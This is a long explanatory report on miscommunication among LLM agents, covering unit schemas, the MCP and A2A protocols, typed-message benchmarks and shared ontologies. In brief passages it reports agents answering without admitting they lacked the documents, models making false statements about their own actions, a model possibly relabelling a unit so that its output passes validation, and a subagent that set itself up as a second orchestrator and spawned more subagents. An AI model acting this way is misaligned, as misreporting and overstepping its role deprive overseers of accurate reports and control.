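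Another kind of failure is harder to classify. Some agents asked others to analyse documents that only the requesting agent had. Some recipients pointed this out, but others answered from assumptions without mentioning that they lacked the documents. Those recipients may have misunderstood which documents the request meant, or they may have understood and guessed anyway. The logs show what they had and what they wrote, but not how they interpreted the request.

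To tell these cases apart, researchers would need the intended meaning and the receiver's reading as well as the message. One way to get them is:

1. Write down what the sender has to convey in a fixed form, before it writes anything. In the hospital example from the first section, this could be "rank patients by how soon they need care".
2. Let the sender turn it into an ordinary message, and save the exact text.
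3. Give the same text to several receivers, and to the same receiver in different contexts.
4. Before each receiver acts, have it choose from a fixed list what the message asks for.
5. Record what it then does and whether the task succeeds.

Each kind of failure would then leave a different trace:

| What the researchers compare | What a difference means |
|---|---|
| The facts and the intended meaning | The sender was wrong or dishonest |
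| The text sent and the text received | The message was lost or damaged |
| The intended meaning and the receiver's choice | The receiver misread the message |
| The receiver's choice and its action | The receiver understood, but ignored the message or did the task badly |

The third step helps show where a misreading comes from. If nearly all receivers choose the same wrong meaning, the sender probably worded the message badly. If they split between two meanings, the wording allows both, and the outcome depends on which receiver gets the message. If one receiver changes its choice when only the context changes, it has no stable convention for reading that message.

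Small experiments already meet most of these conditions. The game with the cat, the dog and the light and the tests of probability words both recorded the message, what the sender had to convey and how the receiver read it. But the messages were single signals or short phrases, and no team's work depended on them.

The fourth step may change the result, since an agent may think more carefully about a message if it has to say how it understood it. In the tests of probability words, asking for explanations changed models' answers. A study would therefore need a second group of receivers that get the same messages but aren't asked how they understood them. If the two groups succeed equally often, asking probably made little difference.

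Counting misreadings would still not show how many failures they cause, because a receiver can misread a message in a task that would have failed anyway. Suppose a team fails at 200 delegated tasks, and researchers find a misreading in 50 of them. They could run those 50 tasks again in two ways, once with the original message and once with the intended meaning given directly to the receiver. The first rerun is needed because language models vary from one run to the next, so some tasks would succeed on a second attempt even with the original message. If 10 tasks succeed with the original message and 30 with the intended meaning, misreading explains about 20 of the 200 failures, or 10 per cent. Without the first rerun, the estimate would have been 15 per cent.

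## Do schemas and typed messages close the gap?

Unit types protect a number only inside the program that declares them, but software can check a message against a schema at the interface. The check can catch only errors that the schema covers, and no schema can guarantee that the sender filled in the fields correctly.

### One thruster record in five versions

The firing used as an illustration earlier gave the orbiter an impulse of 10 pound-seconds, which is 44.5 newton-seconds. A ground program could report it in at least five ways:

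| Record | What a check can catch | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| `10` | Characters that don't form a number | A wrong unit, or a number that isn't an impulse |
| `{"impulse": 10}` | A missing or misnamed field, or text where the number should be | A wrong unit |
| `{"impulse": 10, "unit": "lbf·s"}` | A missing or unknown unit | A correct label that the receiver ignores |
| `{"impulse": 44.5, "unit": "N·s"}`, with no other unit allowed | Any record labelled as pound-seconds | Pound-seconds labelled as newton-seconds |
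| The same, with reference frame, time and a definition of the quantity | A frame, time standard or quantity other than the agreed one, if the sender states it | A false statement in any field |

Putting the orbiter's thruster data in named JSON fields would have helped with the format errors that its engineers noticed. A schema could probably have rejected many of those errors at the first delivery, but it would have accepted every value in pound-seconds.

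A unit field lets the sender label an impulse as pound-seconds, so the receiving program can multiply by 4.45 to convert it to newton-seconds. The label has no effect if the receiving code reads only the impulse. The spelling of units also needs a rule, because a program that compares strings would treat "lbf·s" and "pound-seconds" as different units.

A schema that allows only "N·s" would have enforced the unit in the orbiter's specification. If SM_FORCES had labelled its figures correctly as pound-seconds, the navigation software would have rejected the first file, making the silent failure obvious.

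The fullest version might look like this:

```
{
  "quantity": "total impulse on the spacecraft from one firing",
  "impulse": [0, 0, 44.5],
  "unit": "N·s",
  "frame": "spacecraft axes",
  "start": "1999-04-20T06:15:00Z"
}
```

The three numbers give the push along three axes, and the "Z" marks the time as UTC. The frame matters because the spacecraft's own axes turn with the spacecraft. Under the abandoned plan to rotate the orbiter by 180 degrees every day, a push at right angles to the rotation axis would have had the same three numbers along those axes before and after a rotation, even though its direction in space had reversed.

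The definition matters because a firing can consist of several pulses. Suppose a firing has four equal pulses, and the sender reports the impulse of one while the receiver expects the total. The record then gives 11.1 newton-seconds instead of 44.5, an error nearly as large as the orbiter's even though the unit is right. A definition in the record would expose the difference, but the definition is a sentence, which the people who write the two programs can still read differently.

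### A label is only the sender's claim

Suppose that the developers of SM_FORCES had worked with the schema that allows only newton-seconds. The program calculates 10 pound-seconds, as before, and then adds the label that the schema demands:

`{"impulse": 10, "unit": "N·s"}`

This record passes. A correct program that reports a real impulse of 10 newton-seconds would send the same characters, so no schema can accept one record and reject the other. Limits on the number's size would help only if real firings never came near 10 newton-seconds.

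A strict schema may even make a false label more likely than an open unit field does. If only one value is allowed, a programmer can type "N·s" once as fixed text, and it will appear beside whatever number the program produces. The developers of SM_FORCES could have copied the label and still left out the conversion. Having the program generate the label from the number's unit type would be safer, because a false label would then require a mistake earlier in the program.

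The receiver needs data that didn't come through the same program to expose a false label, such as the velocity changes calculated by the orbiter's own software. Comparing those with the record requires the craft's mass and a rule for how much disagreement to tolerate, and a schema for the record provides neither. The second source also must not share the first one's error. If the onboard software had used the same figures in pound-seconds, the two results would have agreed even though both were wrong.

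### Numbers beside probability words

A numerical range can clarify a word such as "likely" in roughly the way a unit clarifies a number. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a fixed set of such words in its reports, and its guidelines define "likely" as 66 to 100 per cent and "unlikely" as 0 to 33 per cent. *Words or Numbers?* (Bodenberger and Thommes, 2025) reports that research by Budescu and colleagues in 2012 and 2014 showed that adding numerical ranges to the words can bring readers' understanding closer to what the writers meant.

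A range helps less when the decision depends on where in the range the true value lies. The pipeline agent from the earlier example shuts down the pipeline if the chance of a leak is above 45 per cent. It could decide from a single number, but not from a report that a leak is "about as likely as not (33–66 per cent)".

Bodenberger and Thommes also tested whether people act differently on words and numbers. They gave 200 people in the United Kingdom lottery tickets that could each win 200 pence, and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each one. One group saw the chance of winning as a number, such as 75 per cent, and the other saw an IPCC phrase, such as "likely". For medium and high chances, the people who saw phrases set significantly lower prices. This was true even of those who translated the phrases into the intended numbers when asked afterwards.

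So a receiver can decode a message correctly and still act on it differently. The researchers attribute this to people's tendency to avoid ambiguity, since someone who reads a word can't be sure of having translated it correctly. The experiment compared words alone with numbers alone, so it doesn't show whether putting a range beside the word would remove the difference. It also tested people, and language models may not share their dislike of ambiguity.

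### What the agent protocols standardise

Two protocols are widely used for LLM agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, mainly connects models to tools such as databases and web services. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, connects agents to one another.

In MCP, every tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its inputs, and it can also have a schema for its output. Under the current specification in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), if a tool has an output schema, the server that runs the tool must return results that match it, and the client that called the tool should check them.

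The specification's own example shows that a schema can check a value's type without checking its unit. A weather tool returns a temperature, which the schema requires to be a number. The unit, Celsius, appears only in a description that no validator enforces. Elsewhere on the same page, a similar tool returns the text "72°F". If a server put that 72 in the temperature field, the result would pass validation, and the client would read New York's temperature as 72 °C.

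Humidity causes a similar problem. The specification's example gives it as a percentage, 65, while the Model Context Protocol's Python guide, *Structured Output*, gives it as a fraction, 0.83. Both are plain numbers, so a client written for percentages would read 0.83 as less than one per cent. Limits on the value would catch this mistake in only one direction, because a field that allows 0 to 1 rejects 65 but one that allows 0 to 100 accepts 0.83.

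The same guide shows that validation can catch a missing field. When an outside weather service stops sending the humidity, the tool reports an error instead of returning an incomplete result. Since a 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol schemas can also combine conditions, for example by accepting a result that fits any of several forms. These conditions still apply only to the message, so they can't detect a false label.

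Many tools don't use this part of the protocol. *Tools* makes the output schema optional. *Structured Content vs Content*, a survey of the code of 22 popular MCP servers, found that 18 returned results only as text. Ten of those turned the data into prose or other formatted text, which leaves a client with no fields to check.

MCP also recommends that when a tool rejects a value, the client should show the error to the model so that it can correct the call and try again. This works well for a missing field but is riskier for a wrong unit. A model that learns that the unit must be "N·s" can multiply its figure by 4.45 or change only the label, and the schema accepts either change. No one seems to have measured how often models change only the label. Error messages can be ambiguous too. The specification's sample error gives the current date as 08/08/2025, which doesn't show whether the day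 or the month comes first.

A2A specifies less about the content of a message. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for version 1 of the protocol, requires each message to have an identifier, a role for its sender and at least one part. A part can hold text, a file or any JSON value. All five versions of the thruster record, including the bare 10, would therefore be valid content for an A2A message.

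An A2A agent lists its skills on a public "agent card", with a written description, keywords, optional examples and the media types it accepts. A media type such as "application/json" specifies the format but not which fields to include. Developers can add what is missing through extensions, and an agent can require its clients to support a particular extension. For example, two space agencies could define an extension for thruster records, but they would have to agree on its content themselves.

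The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also lets agents collaborate without having to share their plans, internal thoughts or how their tools work. Companies that want to keep these details private need this, but it means the receiver can't inspect the rule the sender used to encode a fact.

In their April 2026 survey of 18 protocols, Yuan and colleagues found little support for clarifying a request, aligning context or verifying that an action matches what the sender meant. MCP and A2A are typical in this respect. For example, the protocols can deliver and parse the request "Book a flight to Springfield", but they have no built-in way to settle whether it means Springfield, Illinois, or Springfield, Massachusetts. Developers handle such cases in their own prompts and code, which Yuan and colleagues consider a hidden burden because each application solves the problem separately. MCP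 lets a server answer a call by asking for more input, but the server's developers have to decide when a request is unclear enough to need it.

Some protocols let agents choose the message format. Of the nine protocols classified in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026), most support several predefined schemas, and two let agents negotiate a schema while they run. Agents that agree on which fields a message has may still disagree about what belongs in each field.

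Protocol designers also have a reason to leave the content open. Sander and colleagues discuss an earlier argument that no protocol can fully achieve versatility, efficiency and ease of adoption at once. The detailed thruster record, for example, is easy for a program to process but useless to an agent that books flights.

### Which errors do developers notice?

Reports from users suggest that type checks turn many errors into visible failures, while errors in well-formed messages tend to go unnoticed. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 255 bug reports from two open-source coding agents, Codex and Gemini-CLI, and two open-source frameworks for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. Each failure depended on both a particular response from the model and how the surrounding software handled it.

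| What the model did | Reports | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Put an unexpected value in a tool call | 62 | 9 (15%) |
| Didn't follow the required message template | 49 | 19 (39%) |
| Ignored instructions in an otherwise acceptable reply | 67 | 54 (81%) |
| Made a false statement about what it had done or seen | 20 | 18 (90%) |

Most of the unexpected values caused a crash, an error message or a series of failed retries, all of which somebody notices. In an example from *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), the manager agent in a CrewAI team passed a structured object to a tool whose schema required text. Validation rejected the object, and a developer proposed enforcing a JSON format for such messages.

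A value can also have the right type and still mean something different to the receiver. In one of the Gemini-CLI reports studied by Chen and colleagues, the model wrote a description of a code change that contained backticks, which programmers use to set off code. The command shell that received the description treats text between backticks as a command to run, so it dropped those words. The description was a valid string, so no type check could have caught this semantic mismatch.

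In a Codex report, an orchestrator created a subagent and gave it a copy of the conversation, with a note telling it to treat the next message as its own task. The transfer worked as designed, but the subagent took its instructions from the copied conversation instead, acted as a second orchestrator and tried to create more subagents.

The percentages probably understate how many failures are silent, because people can only report failures they discover. They also don't measure misreadings, since a model may understand an instruction and still ignore it.

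### Do teams do better with typed messages?

The clearest benefit so far is that typed messages are shorter. In *MASBench*, Chu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents a question and split the evidence between them so that neither could answer alone. Some pairs wrote freely, while others used typed messages to request information, share evidence and give a final answer. Typed messages raised the five models' average scores by 1.5 to 28.4 per cent and reduced the text they exchanged by 45 to 73 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the largest relative gain, from 26.1 to 33.5 out of 100.

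Another of their tests comes closer to the problem of meaning, because the typed messages referred to things in a game. Teams of four to eight agents collected resources on a grid, each seeing only the area around it, and the messages had fields for the sender's state, observations and plans. When agents could choose whom to write to, these fields raised the four models' average scores by 1.1 to 2.3 points out of 100 and reduced the text exchanged by 20 to 46 per cent. The gain in score is small and could come from agents leaving out less information as easily as from fewer misreadings.

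The most impressive results come from a third test, in which five agents with private calendars had to agree on a meeting time. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite succeeded in 36.5 per cent of cases with free negotiation and a structured memory, and adding a protocol raised this to 62.5 per cent. But the protocol also took the agents through a fixed sequence of searching, proposing and voting, and they might have done just as well following that sequence in plain English.

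*CypherMAS* (Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy, 2026) found no consistent advantage for typed messages. Each agent in the benchmark had an encrypted message that only one other agent could decode. Agents could write only to their direct neighbours, so requests and replies often had to pass through several others. In the typed version, agents chose among three actions with fixed fields: requesting a decryption, returning one or forwarding a message. In the other version, they wrote free-form messages.

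The researchers tested eleven open-weight models in teams of 25, connected in four different patterns. Averaged over the four patterns, success rates were higher with free text than with typed messages for seven models and lower for four. Free text raised Qwen3.8-27B's rate from 83 to 97 per cent but lowered Gemma4-31B's from 94 to 87 per cent. The effect on the number of messages also varied. When the agents formed a chain, GLM-5.2 sent about twice as many messages in the typed version, and nearly half of those were duplicates, while Qwen3.6-27B sent about twice as many in free text.

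These results are about routing. The content was a cipher that agents had to pass on exactly, so they had no vague terms to interpret, and Kostromin and colleagues state that the benchmark doesn't measure how agents cope with unclear language. They also ran each configuration only three times, and some results varied widely between runs. The experiment does show that a fixed format doesn't automatically make agents more reliable, even at a mechanical task that seems well suited to one.

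### Does a forced format make models less accurate?

In 2024, researchers reported that language models reasoned less well when they had to answer in a fixed format such as JSON than when they could write freely. One plausible reason is the order of the fields. If the answer comes before the explanation, the model has to answer before working through the problem.

A recent comparison of agent teams partly supports the claim. For *MAS-PromptBench*, Bai and Shi (2026) tested three message formats on two sets of tasks, one of questions that require several pieces of evidence and one of programming problems. They then applied two methods of prompt optimisation, in which software repeatedly revises the agents' standing instructions and looks for versions that score better. The average scores were:

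| Message format | Original instructions | After optimisation with GEPA | After optimisation with MIPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 21.1 | 22.8 | 21.3 |
| Set headings with free text under each | 18.6 | 21.0 | 23.4 |
| Fixed fields, with values from a limited set | 17.9 | 22.1 | 24.1 |

Bai and Shi emphasise that optimisation helps more when messages have more structure. GEPA added 1.6 points for free text and 4.3 for fixed fields, while MIPRO added 0.1 and 6.3. But the teams with fixed fields started 3.2 points behind (first column). With GEPA, they closed most of that gap but still finished slightly behind free text. With MIPRO, they finished 2.8 points ahead.

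That last result depends heavily on one of the eight combinations of task and team structure in each average. The score for that combination rose from 28 to 48, which accounts for 2.5 of the 6.3 points. The safest conclusion is that a fixed format can lower scores by a few points when developers add it to a team without adjusting the instructions, and that better instructions can recover most or all of the loss.

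How much a format hurts performance also depends on what it applies to. *MASBench* counted the agents' private reasoning separately from their messages, so the typed format applied only to the messages. This may partly explain why its scores rose. A developer can let a model think and draft in ordinary language and then have it fill in the fields. That avoids forcing the reasoning into a format, but the model can still make mistakes when it converts its draft into the fields.

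A format can also lose information that the designer didn't anticipate. Bai and Shi note that limiting each field to a set of options reduces ambiguity but restricts how agents can express the details of a task. If the grid agent in the invented blackout could report a substation only as "working" or "failed", it would have to choose "working", and the warning that the substation was still fragile would be lost. A third option, "working but fragile", would solve the problem if the designer had thought of it. Otherwise the agent needs a comment field, and a schema can check that the comment is text but not how another agent will interpret it.

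## Can a shared ontology make agents mean the same thing?

A schema can require a "priority" field and limit it to whole numbers from 1 to 5, but it can't establish what a priority of 1 means. An ontology is meant to supply that meaning with formal definitions.

*A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications* (Gruber, 1993) defined an ontology as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization". A conceptualization is a simplified view of which things exist in some part of the world and how they can relate. Each term in an ontology has a description in ordinary language and usually some axioms, which are logical statements that must hold whenever an agent uses the term.

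One of Gruber's examples is the relation "connects", for models of machines. Its axiom is:

connects(x, y) ⇒ x and y are components, and neither is a subpart of the other

If a message states that an engine connects to its own piston, a program that knows the piston is part of the engine can reject the message. But the axiom gives only the conditions that every connection must meet. One agent might use "connects" for parts that touch, and another for parts joined by a wire. Both obey the axiom as long as they apply the word only to separate components, yet they disagree about a battery wired to a motor it doesn't touch. The written description calls "connects" the most general connection between components, which might have helped a person, but Gruber's software, Ontolingua, passed such descriptions along without interpreting them.

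Gruber was modest about what a common ontology could achieve. By his definition, an agent commits to one if its observable actions are logically consistent with it. He added in a footnote that the programmers, rather than the agents, "share the meanings" of the terms. He called the usefulness of common ontologies for sharing knowledge a hypothesis.

### Why axioms leave room for disagreement

*Formal Ontology and Information Systems* (Guarino, 1998) gives a formal account of the gap. In logic, an interpretation assigns a thing, a set of things or a relation to each word in a vocabulary. A model of an ontology is an interpretation that makes all its axioms true. The axiom above can have one model that uses the relation "touches" and another that uses "has a wire to".

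The people who write an ontology have only some of its models in mind. To describe these intended models, Guarino represents a conceptualization as a triple:

C = ⟨D, W, ℜ⟩

D is the set of things under discussion, W is the set of possible situations, and ℜ is a set of conceptual relations. A conceptual relation is a rule that determines, for every situation in W, which things stand in the relation. For toy blocks on a table, the meaning of "above" is the rule that determines which blocks are above which others in any arrangement. A list of which blocks are above which others now can't be the meaning, because the list changes when somebody moves a block.

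Axioms only approximate the intended models, and usually admit others too. Let M(O) be the models of an ontology O, and let I_A and I_B be the models that agents A and B intend. The following is possible:

I_A and I_B both lie inside M(O), but have no model in common

Both agents then satisfy every axiom while meaning different things. A program that checks their messages for logical consistency may find nothing wrong. Guarino described a version of this problem in which two ontologies overlap but their intended models don't. In lecture slides, Guarino (2006) called the overlap the "area of false agreement".

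Adding axioms shrinks this area but makes an ontology harder to write and slower to reason with. Guarino therefore distinguished detailed reference ontologies, which people consult to agree on meanings, from coarse ones that a running system can use. The coarse ones are for users who already agree on the underlying conceptualization. Agents from different organisations may lack that agreement, so the ontologies that are easiest for software to use may not suit them.

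### A priority scale that works in both directions

Suppose two hospital agents share an ontology with three axioms:

1. Every case has exactly one priority, a whole number from 1 to 5.
2. The five priorities stand for five different levels of urgency.
3. If one priority lies between two others in number, it also lies between them in urgency.

Agent A treats 1 as the most urgent, and agent B treats 5 as the most urgent:

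| Priority in the message | Agent A's reading | Agent B's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most urgent | Least urgent |
| 2 | Second most urgent | Second least urgent |
| 3 | Middle | Middle |
| 4 | Second least urgent | Second most urgent |
| 5 | Least urgent | Most urgent |

The first two axioms hold for both agents. The third does too, because reversing the scale replaces each priority p with 6 − p. If a < b < c, then 6 − a > 6 − b > 6 − c, so b stays in the middle. When A sends a case with priority 1, B puts the patient at the back of the queue, and neither agent has violated an axiom. A test with a priority of 3 would pass because 3 means the same on both scales, just as a test at −40 degrees would pass in the greenhouse.

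The first two axioms allow 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to match the numbers with the levels of urgency. The third reduces these to two, one in each direction. A fourth axiom, "priority 1 is more urgent than priority 2", leaves only one.

This fixes the direction if both agents mean the same thing by "urgent". But A might judge urgency by time and B by severity, as in the triage example from the first section. Each ranking can satisfy all four axioms, so the agents would now disagree about the meaning of "urgent" instead of "priority".

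An agreed example links the numbers to specific cases instead of to another word. The designers could state that a cardiac arrest has priority 1 and a request for a repeat prescription has priority 5. This rules out the reversed scale, but it doesn't separate time from severity, because the cardiac arrest is both more urgent and more severe than the prescription request. A better example would compare a minor cut that needs stitches today with a serious but slow-growing tumour whose treatment can start next month. If the designers require the cut to have the lower number, B can't be ranking by severity alone.

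The designers could also define priority 1 as "a doctor sees the patient within ten minutes". The agents then need to agree on whether the ten minutes start at arrival or after registration, and whether a video call counts as seeing the patient. These are narrower questions than what "urgent" means. The designers can stop refining the definition once the remaining differences no longer affect what the receiver does.

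### Messages that name their ontology

In the 1990s, researchers designed languages for software agents in which a message could name the ontology it used. In *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages*, Labrou, Finin and Peng (1999) trace this work to the Knowledge Sharing Effort, which the US defence research agency DARPA started around 1990. The effort separated three tasks: translating between formal languages, keeping the meaning of terms uniform across programs, and letting agents ask, tell and request things. Ontologies were meant for the second task, and a language called KQML for the third.

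KQML's message types follow the theory of speech acts, which treats an utterance as an action such as asserting, asking or promising. In an example from Labrou and colleagues, an agent asks a stock server for the price of IBM shares. The message has the type `ask-one`, the content `(PRICE IBM ?price)` and the ontology `NYSE-TICKS`. The server replies with a `tell` message whose content is `(PRICE IBM 14)`.

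The reply doesn't state a currency, or whether 14 is the price of the last sale or a current offer. The receiver has to know this from the ontology. KQML software ignores the content except to find where it ends, so the ontology field points to a convention that the programmers on both sides still have to implement in the same way.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards organisation of companies and universities, developed a similar language called FIPA ACL. FIPA's *ACL Message Structure Specification* (2000) requires only the message type, and it allows a sender to leave out the ontology field if the agents share an understanding of which ontology applies.

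FIPA's *Ontology Service Specification* (2000) assumes that two agents who want to converse share an ontology, and claims that this "ensures that the agents ascribe the same meaning" to the symbols they use. But it later describes axioms as approximating meaning. If Guarino is right, a shared ontology ensures shared meaning only if its axioms exclude every unintended reading that matters.

In practice, programs check much less than meaning. JADE, a platform for building agents, automatically performs what its documentation calls "semantic checks" on content. The documentation's example is a check that a person's age is an integer. Like a schema's type check, it can't tell an age in years from one in months.

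#### Meanings defined by belief

The designers of both languages also tried to define the message types themselves. According to Labrou and colleagues, a FIPA agent may send an "inform" message with content φ only if two conditions hold:

- The sender believes φ.
- The sender does not believe that the receiver already has a view about φ.

The expected effect is that the receiver comes to believe φ, though the sender can't count on this.

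KQML's "tell" looks like the same message type, but in one formal account its sender must also know that the receiver wants the information, so an agent can't use "tell" to volunteer a fact. Labrou and colleagues concluded that exact translation between the two languages is impossible in general, although programmers whose agents have no explicit beliefs might not care about the difference. They also expected programmers to follow their own intuitions about what the message types meant. Even after eight years of use, different implementations of KQML generally couldn't work together. Labrou and colleagues thought this was mainly because research groups had little reason to make them compatible.

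### Who can check what an agent believes?

In 1998, Munindar Singh and Michael Wooldridge published separate objections to defining messages by the sender's mental state. *Speech-Act Based Communication in Agent Programming* summarises the problem as being that nobody can determine in general whether a program follows such definitions when it claims to. In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Wooldridge (1998) looked for definitions that would let an independent observer check whether a program follows them.

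Suppose a stock server reports a price of 14. One server might store the price in a table, another might calculate it on request, and a third might repeat what another program sent. To check whether each server believes the price, an observer would need a rule for identifying beliefs in its code or memory. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, wrote that no one understood how to attribute mental states like FIPA's to programs. This isn't much easier with an LLM agent, because its statement that it believes something is just another message.

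Wooldridge's solution was to replace belief with a technical notion of knowledge. A program knows φ if φ is true in every possible state of the whole system in which the program's state is the same as it is now. For example, a program whose variable `closed` is 1 knows that a valve is closed if the system can never reach a state where `closed` is 1 and the valve is open. An engineer can try to prove this from the code and a model of the system, but an outsider who sees only the messages can't. An LLM agent also has far too many possible states to check one by one.

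A perfect test of belief would still miss the reversed priority scale. Agent A can sincerely believe that a case has priority 1 and meet both of FIPA's conditions when it informs B. B then comes to believe that the case has priority 1, but leaves the patient until last because 1 is the lowest priority on its scale. FIPA's definition covers the act of informing and relies on the ontology for the meaning of the content.

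Singh (1999) proposed defining messages by the social commitments they create, because the beliefs and intentions of independently built agents "cannot be uniformly determined". For example, a server that offers shares at 14 dollars might commit to selling at that price to anyone who accepts within a minute. An observer with a record of the offers and sales can check whether the server kept the commitment without knowing its internal state.

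The hospital could attach a commitment to each priority. For example, if B accepted a case with priority 1, it would have to arrange for a doctor to see the patient within ten minutes. B, which reads the scale in reverse, would then break this commitment. The patient would still wait too long, but anyone could find the failure in the log and use the rule to tell which agent was wrong. The controllers handling Avianca flight 52 had no such rule for "priority". However, two agents may still disagree about what the wording of a commitment obliges them to do.

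### Converting between declared contexts

Agents can keep different conventions if each declares its own and a program converts between them. *Context Interchange* (Goh, Bressan and colleagues, 1997) describes such a system for databases. The databases share general concepts, such as "money amount", and each has a context, a list of statements about how to read its figures. When somebody sends a query, a program called a context mediator compares the contexts and adds the necessary conversions.

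In their example, a user wants to know which companies had more revenue than expenses. The figures for the Japanese company NTT are in two databases:

| | Revenue, database 1 | Expenses, database 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored figure | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Declared currency | Yen | US dollars |
| Declared scale | Thousands | Single units |
| Value in US dollars | 9,600,000 | 5,000,000 |

A direct comparison of the stored figures leaves NTT out of the answer. The mediator uses an exchange rate of 0.0096 dollars per yen and calculates:

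1,000,000 × 1,000 × 0.0096 = 9,600,000 US dollars

NTT therefore made a profit of 4.6 million dollars. The first database gives figures in each company's local currency and states them in thousands only if they are in yen, so the mediator splits the query into three cases: dollars, yen and all other currencies. It also looks up the currencies and exchange rates in two other tables that the user never mentioned.

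The mediator identifies the conflict between the two databases by comparing their contexts, so nobody has to describe it. This saves more work as the number of databases grows. With 150 databases that all use different conventions, writing a separate converter for every pair and direction would require 150 × 149 = 22,350 programs, while a mediator needs 150 contexts and a rule for each kind of conversion. Users can also query where two contexts differ. In this example, a query about the scale of the revenue figures returns NTT, with a scale of 1,000 in one context and 1 in the other.

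A mediator could completely fix the reversed priority scale. If A declares that 1 is the most urgent and B declares that 5 is, the mediator replaces each priority p with 6 − p, and A's 1 reaches B as a 5. The mediator couldn't convert A's ranking by time into B's ranking by severity, because two patients who need care equally soon can differ greatly in how ill they are. B would need more information about each patient.

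#### A difference that nobody declared

Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare show how three commercial databases reported the results of the car maker Daimler-Benz:

| Database | Net income | Sales | Currency and scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 615,000,000 | 97,737,000,000 | German marks |
| Datastream | 614,995 | 97,736,992 | Thousands of marks |
| Worldscope | 346,577 | 56,268,168 | Thousands of US dollars |

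The first two agree apart from rounding. At the slides' exchange rate of 0.58 dollars per mark, Datastream's figures convert to about 356,700 thousand dollars for net income and 56,687,000 thousand dollars for sales. Worldscope's figures are 2.8 per cent lower for net income and 0.7 per cent lower for sales.

Worldscope's figures imply about 0.564 dollars per mark for net income and 0.576 for sales, so rounding in the exchange rate can't explain both gaps. Perhaps Worldscope used different rates for the two items, or defined net income differently. A mediator given only the currencies and scales would convert the figures without detecting that something else differed.

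### Do trained people choose the same code?

SNOMED CT is a clinical vocabulary with hundreds of thousands of concepts, arranged in hierarchies and connected by formal relations. It gives hospitals a common set of codes for diseases, symptoms and procedures. Researchers have tested how consistently people use it by giving several coders the same material and comparing the codes they choose.

*Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT* reports one such test and discusses two earlier ones. Andrews and colleagues compared the coding companies, and Chiang and colleagues compared the physicians. In the first row below, agreement means that the two annotators' codes matched each other and a reference standard.

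| Who chose the codes | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two annotators, compared with a reference standard | 21.6% of pieces of text |
| Three professional coding companies | 33% |
| Three physicians, using one program to search for codes | 44% |
| Three physicians, using another search program | 53% |

The studies used different material, so the rates don't show that physicians code better than companies. Full agreement among three coders is a strict test, since two may agree when the third doesn't. Different codes don't always matter, either. If one coder records a broken wrist and another names the exact bone, a program that counts fractures will get the same total.

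Even so, the rates are low for people who share a vocabulary and read the same material. They differed over how to encode it, so a receiver who followed every official definition could still get a different account of a patient depending on who chose the codes.

Some disagreements come from words with two related senses. "Fracture", for example, can mean the break in the bone or the patient's condition. To reduce this ambiguity, Andrews and colleagues specified which SNOMED CT hierarchies coders should prefer. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the search program could significantly affect the choice of codes, which suggests that people need shared tools and habits as well as a shared vocabulary.

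*Web-Based Information Infrastructure Increases the Interrater Reliability of Medical Coders* supports this. The study compared six medical coders' choices before and after they received a shared coding tool, using 602 items from medical forms. Their agreement on free text improved significantly. The coders used a different vocabulary, UMLS. The study had no control group, so it is not certain that the tool caused the improvement.

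### LLM agents and shared ontologies

LLM agents can use the natural-language descriptions in an ontology, which earlier programs ignored. Ontolingua couldn't interpret the description of "connects", but a language model can read it and apply it to a battery and a motor. This could settle many cases that the axioms leave open. However, two models may still interpret the description differently, as they may with any other sentence.

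Models could also help with ontology matching, which means finding which terms in two ontologies mean the same thing. In one of FIPA's examples, an aircraft manufacturer's database uses "name" for the name of a part, while an airline's uses "nomenclature". A model could plausibly propose this match from the descriptions. FIPA warned that translating between ontologies is very difficult in general and not always possible.

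Two vocabularies may divide their subject differently. In *Mapping the categories of the Swedish primary health care version of ICD-10*, coders matched diagnostic categories with SNOMED CT concepts. The researchers separated human errors and misunderstandings from obstacles in the structure and content of the two systems. A more careful coder, human or machine, would make fewer errors but still couldn't find an exact match for a category that has none in the other system.

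A matcher can also make mistakes when terms look alike. It would probably match "net income" in Datastream with "net income" in Worldscope, and the descriptions might not show any difference between them. A comparison of the actual figures, like the one for Daimler-Benz, would show that the match needs checking.

Applying an ontology means choosing a term for each new case, and the earlier tests with probability phrases showed that a model can do this consistently without doing it well. If several copies of one model choose the same SNOMED CT code, their agreement may only show that they share a tendency, not that the code is correct.

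In *Semantic Modeling for World-Centered Architectures*, Mantsivoda and Gavrilina (2026) propose giving all agents one explicit model of the world they work in. It records what exists, what state each thing is in, and which actions the rules allow. Agents read this model and can change it only through actions that the ontology declares. In the invented blackout from the first section, the agent that writes public announcements could look up the substation's recorded state instead of interpreting the word "stable". Another agent would still have to choose the state to record, and the available states would have to distinguish a fragile substation from a repaired one.

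Mantsivoda and Gavrilina consider the approach best suited to businesses, governments, finance and healthcare, where concepts are explicit and change slowly. They think it is a poor fit for self-driving cars in open environments, and unsuitable for exploratory work whose concepts don't exist yet. The SNOMED CT results are a reason for caution even in healthcare, because the coders had explicit concepts and still applied them differently. Mantsivoda and Gavrilina present their working platform, Ontobox, as proof that such systems are feasible. Showing that agents misread one another less often on it would require comparing them with agents that do the same work by exchanging messages.

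## Can agents find and repair a misreading themselves?

Schemas and ontologies fix meanings in advance, so they can't cover differences in interpretation that nobody foresaw. People settle many such differences during conversation, by noticing that something has gone wrong and asking. An LLM agent could do the same, since it can write a question as easily as an instruction.

### How people do it

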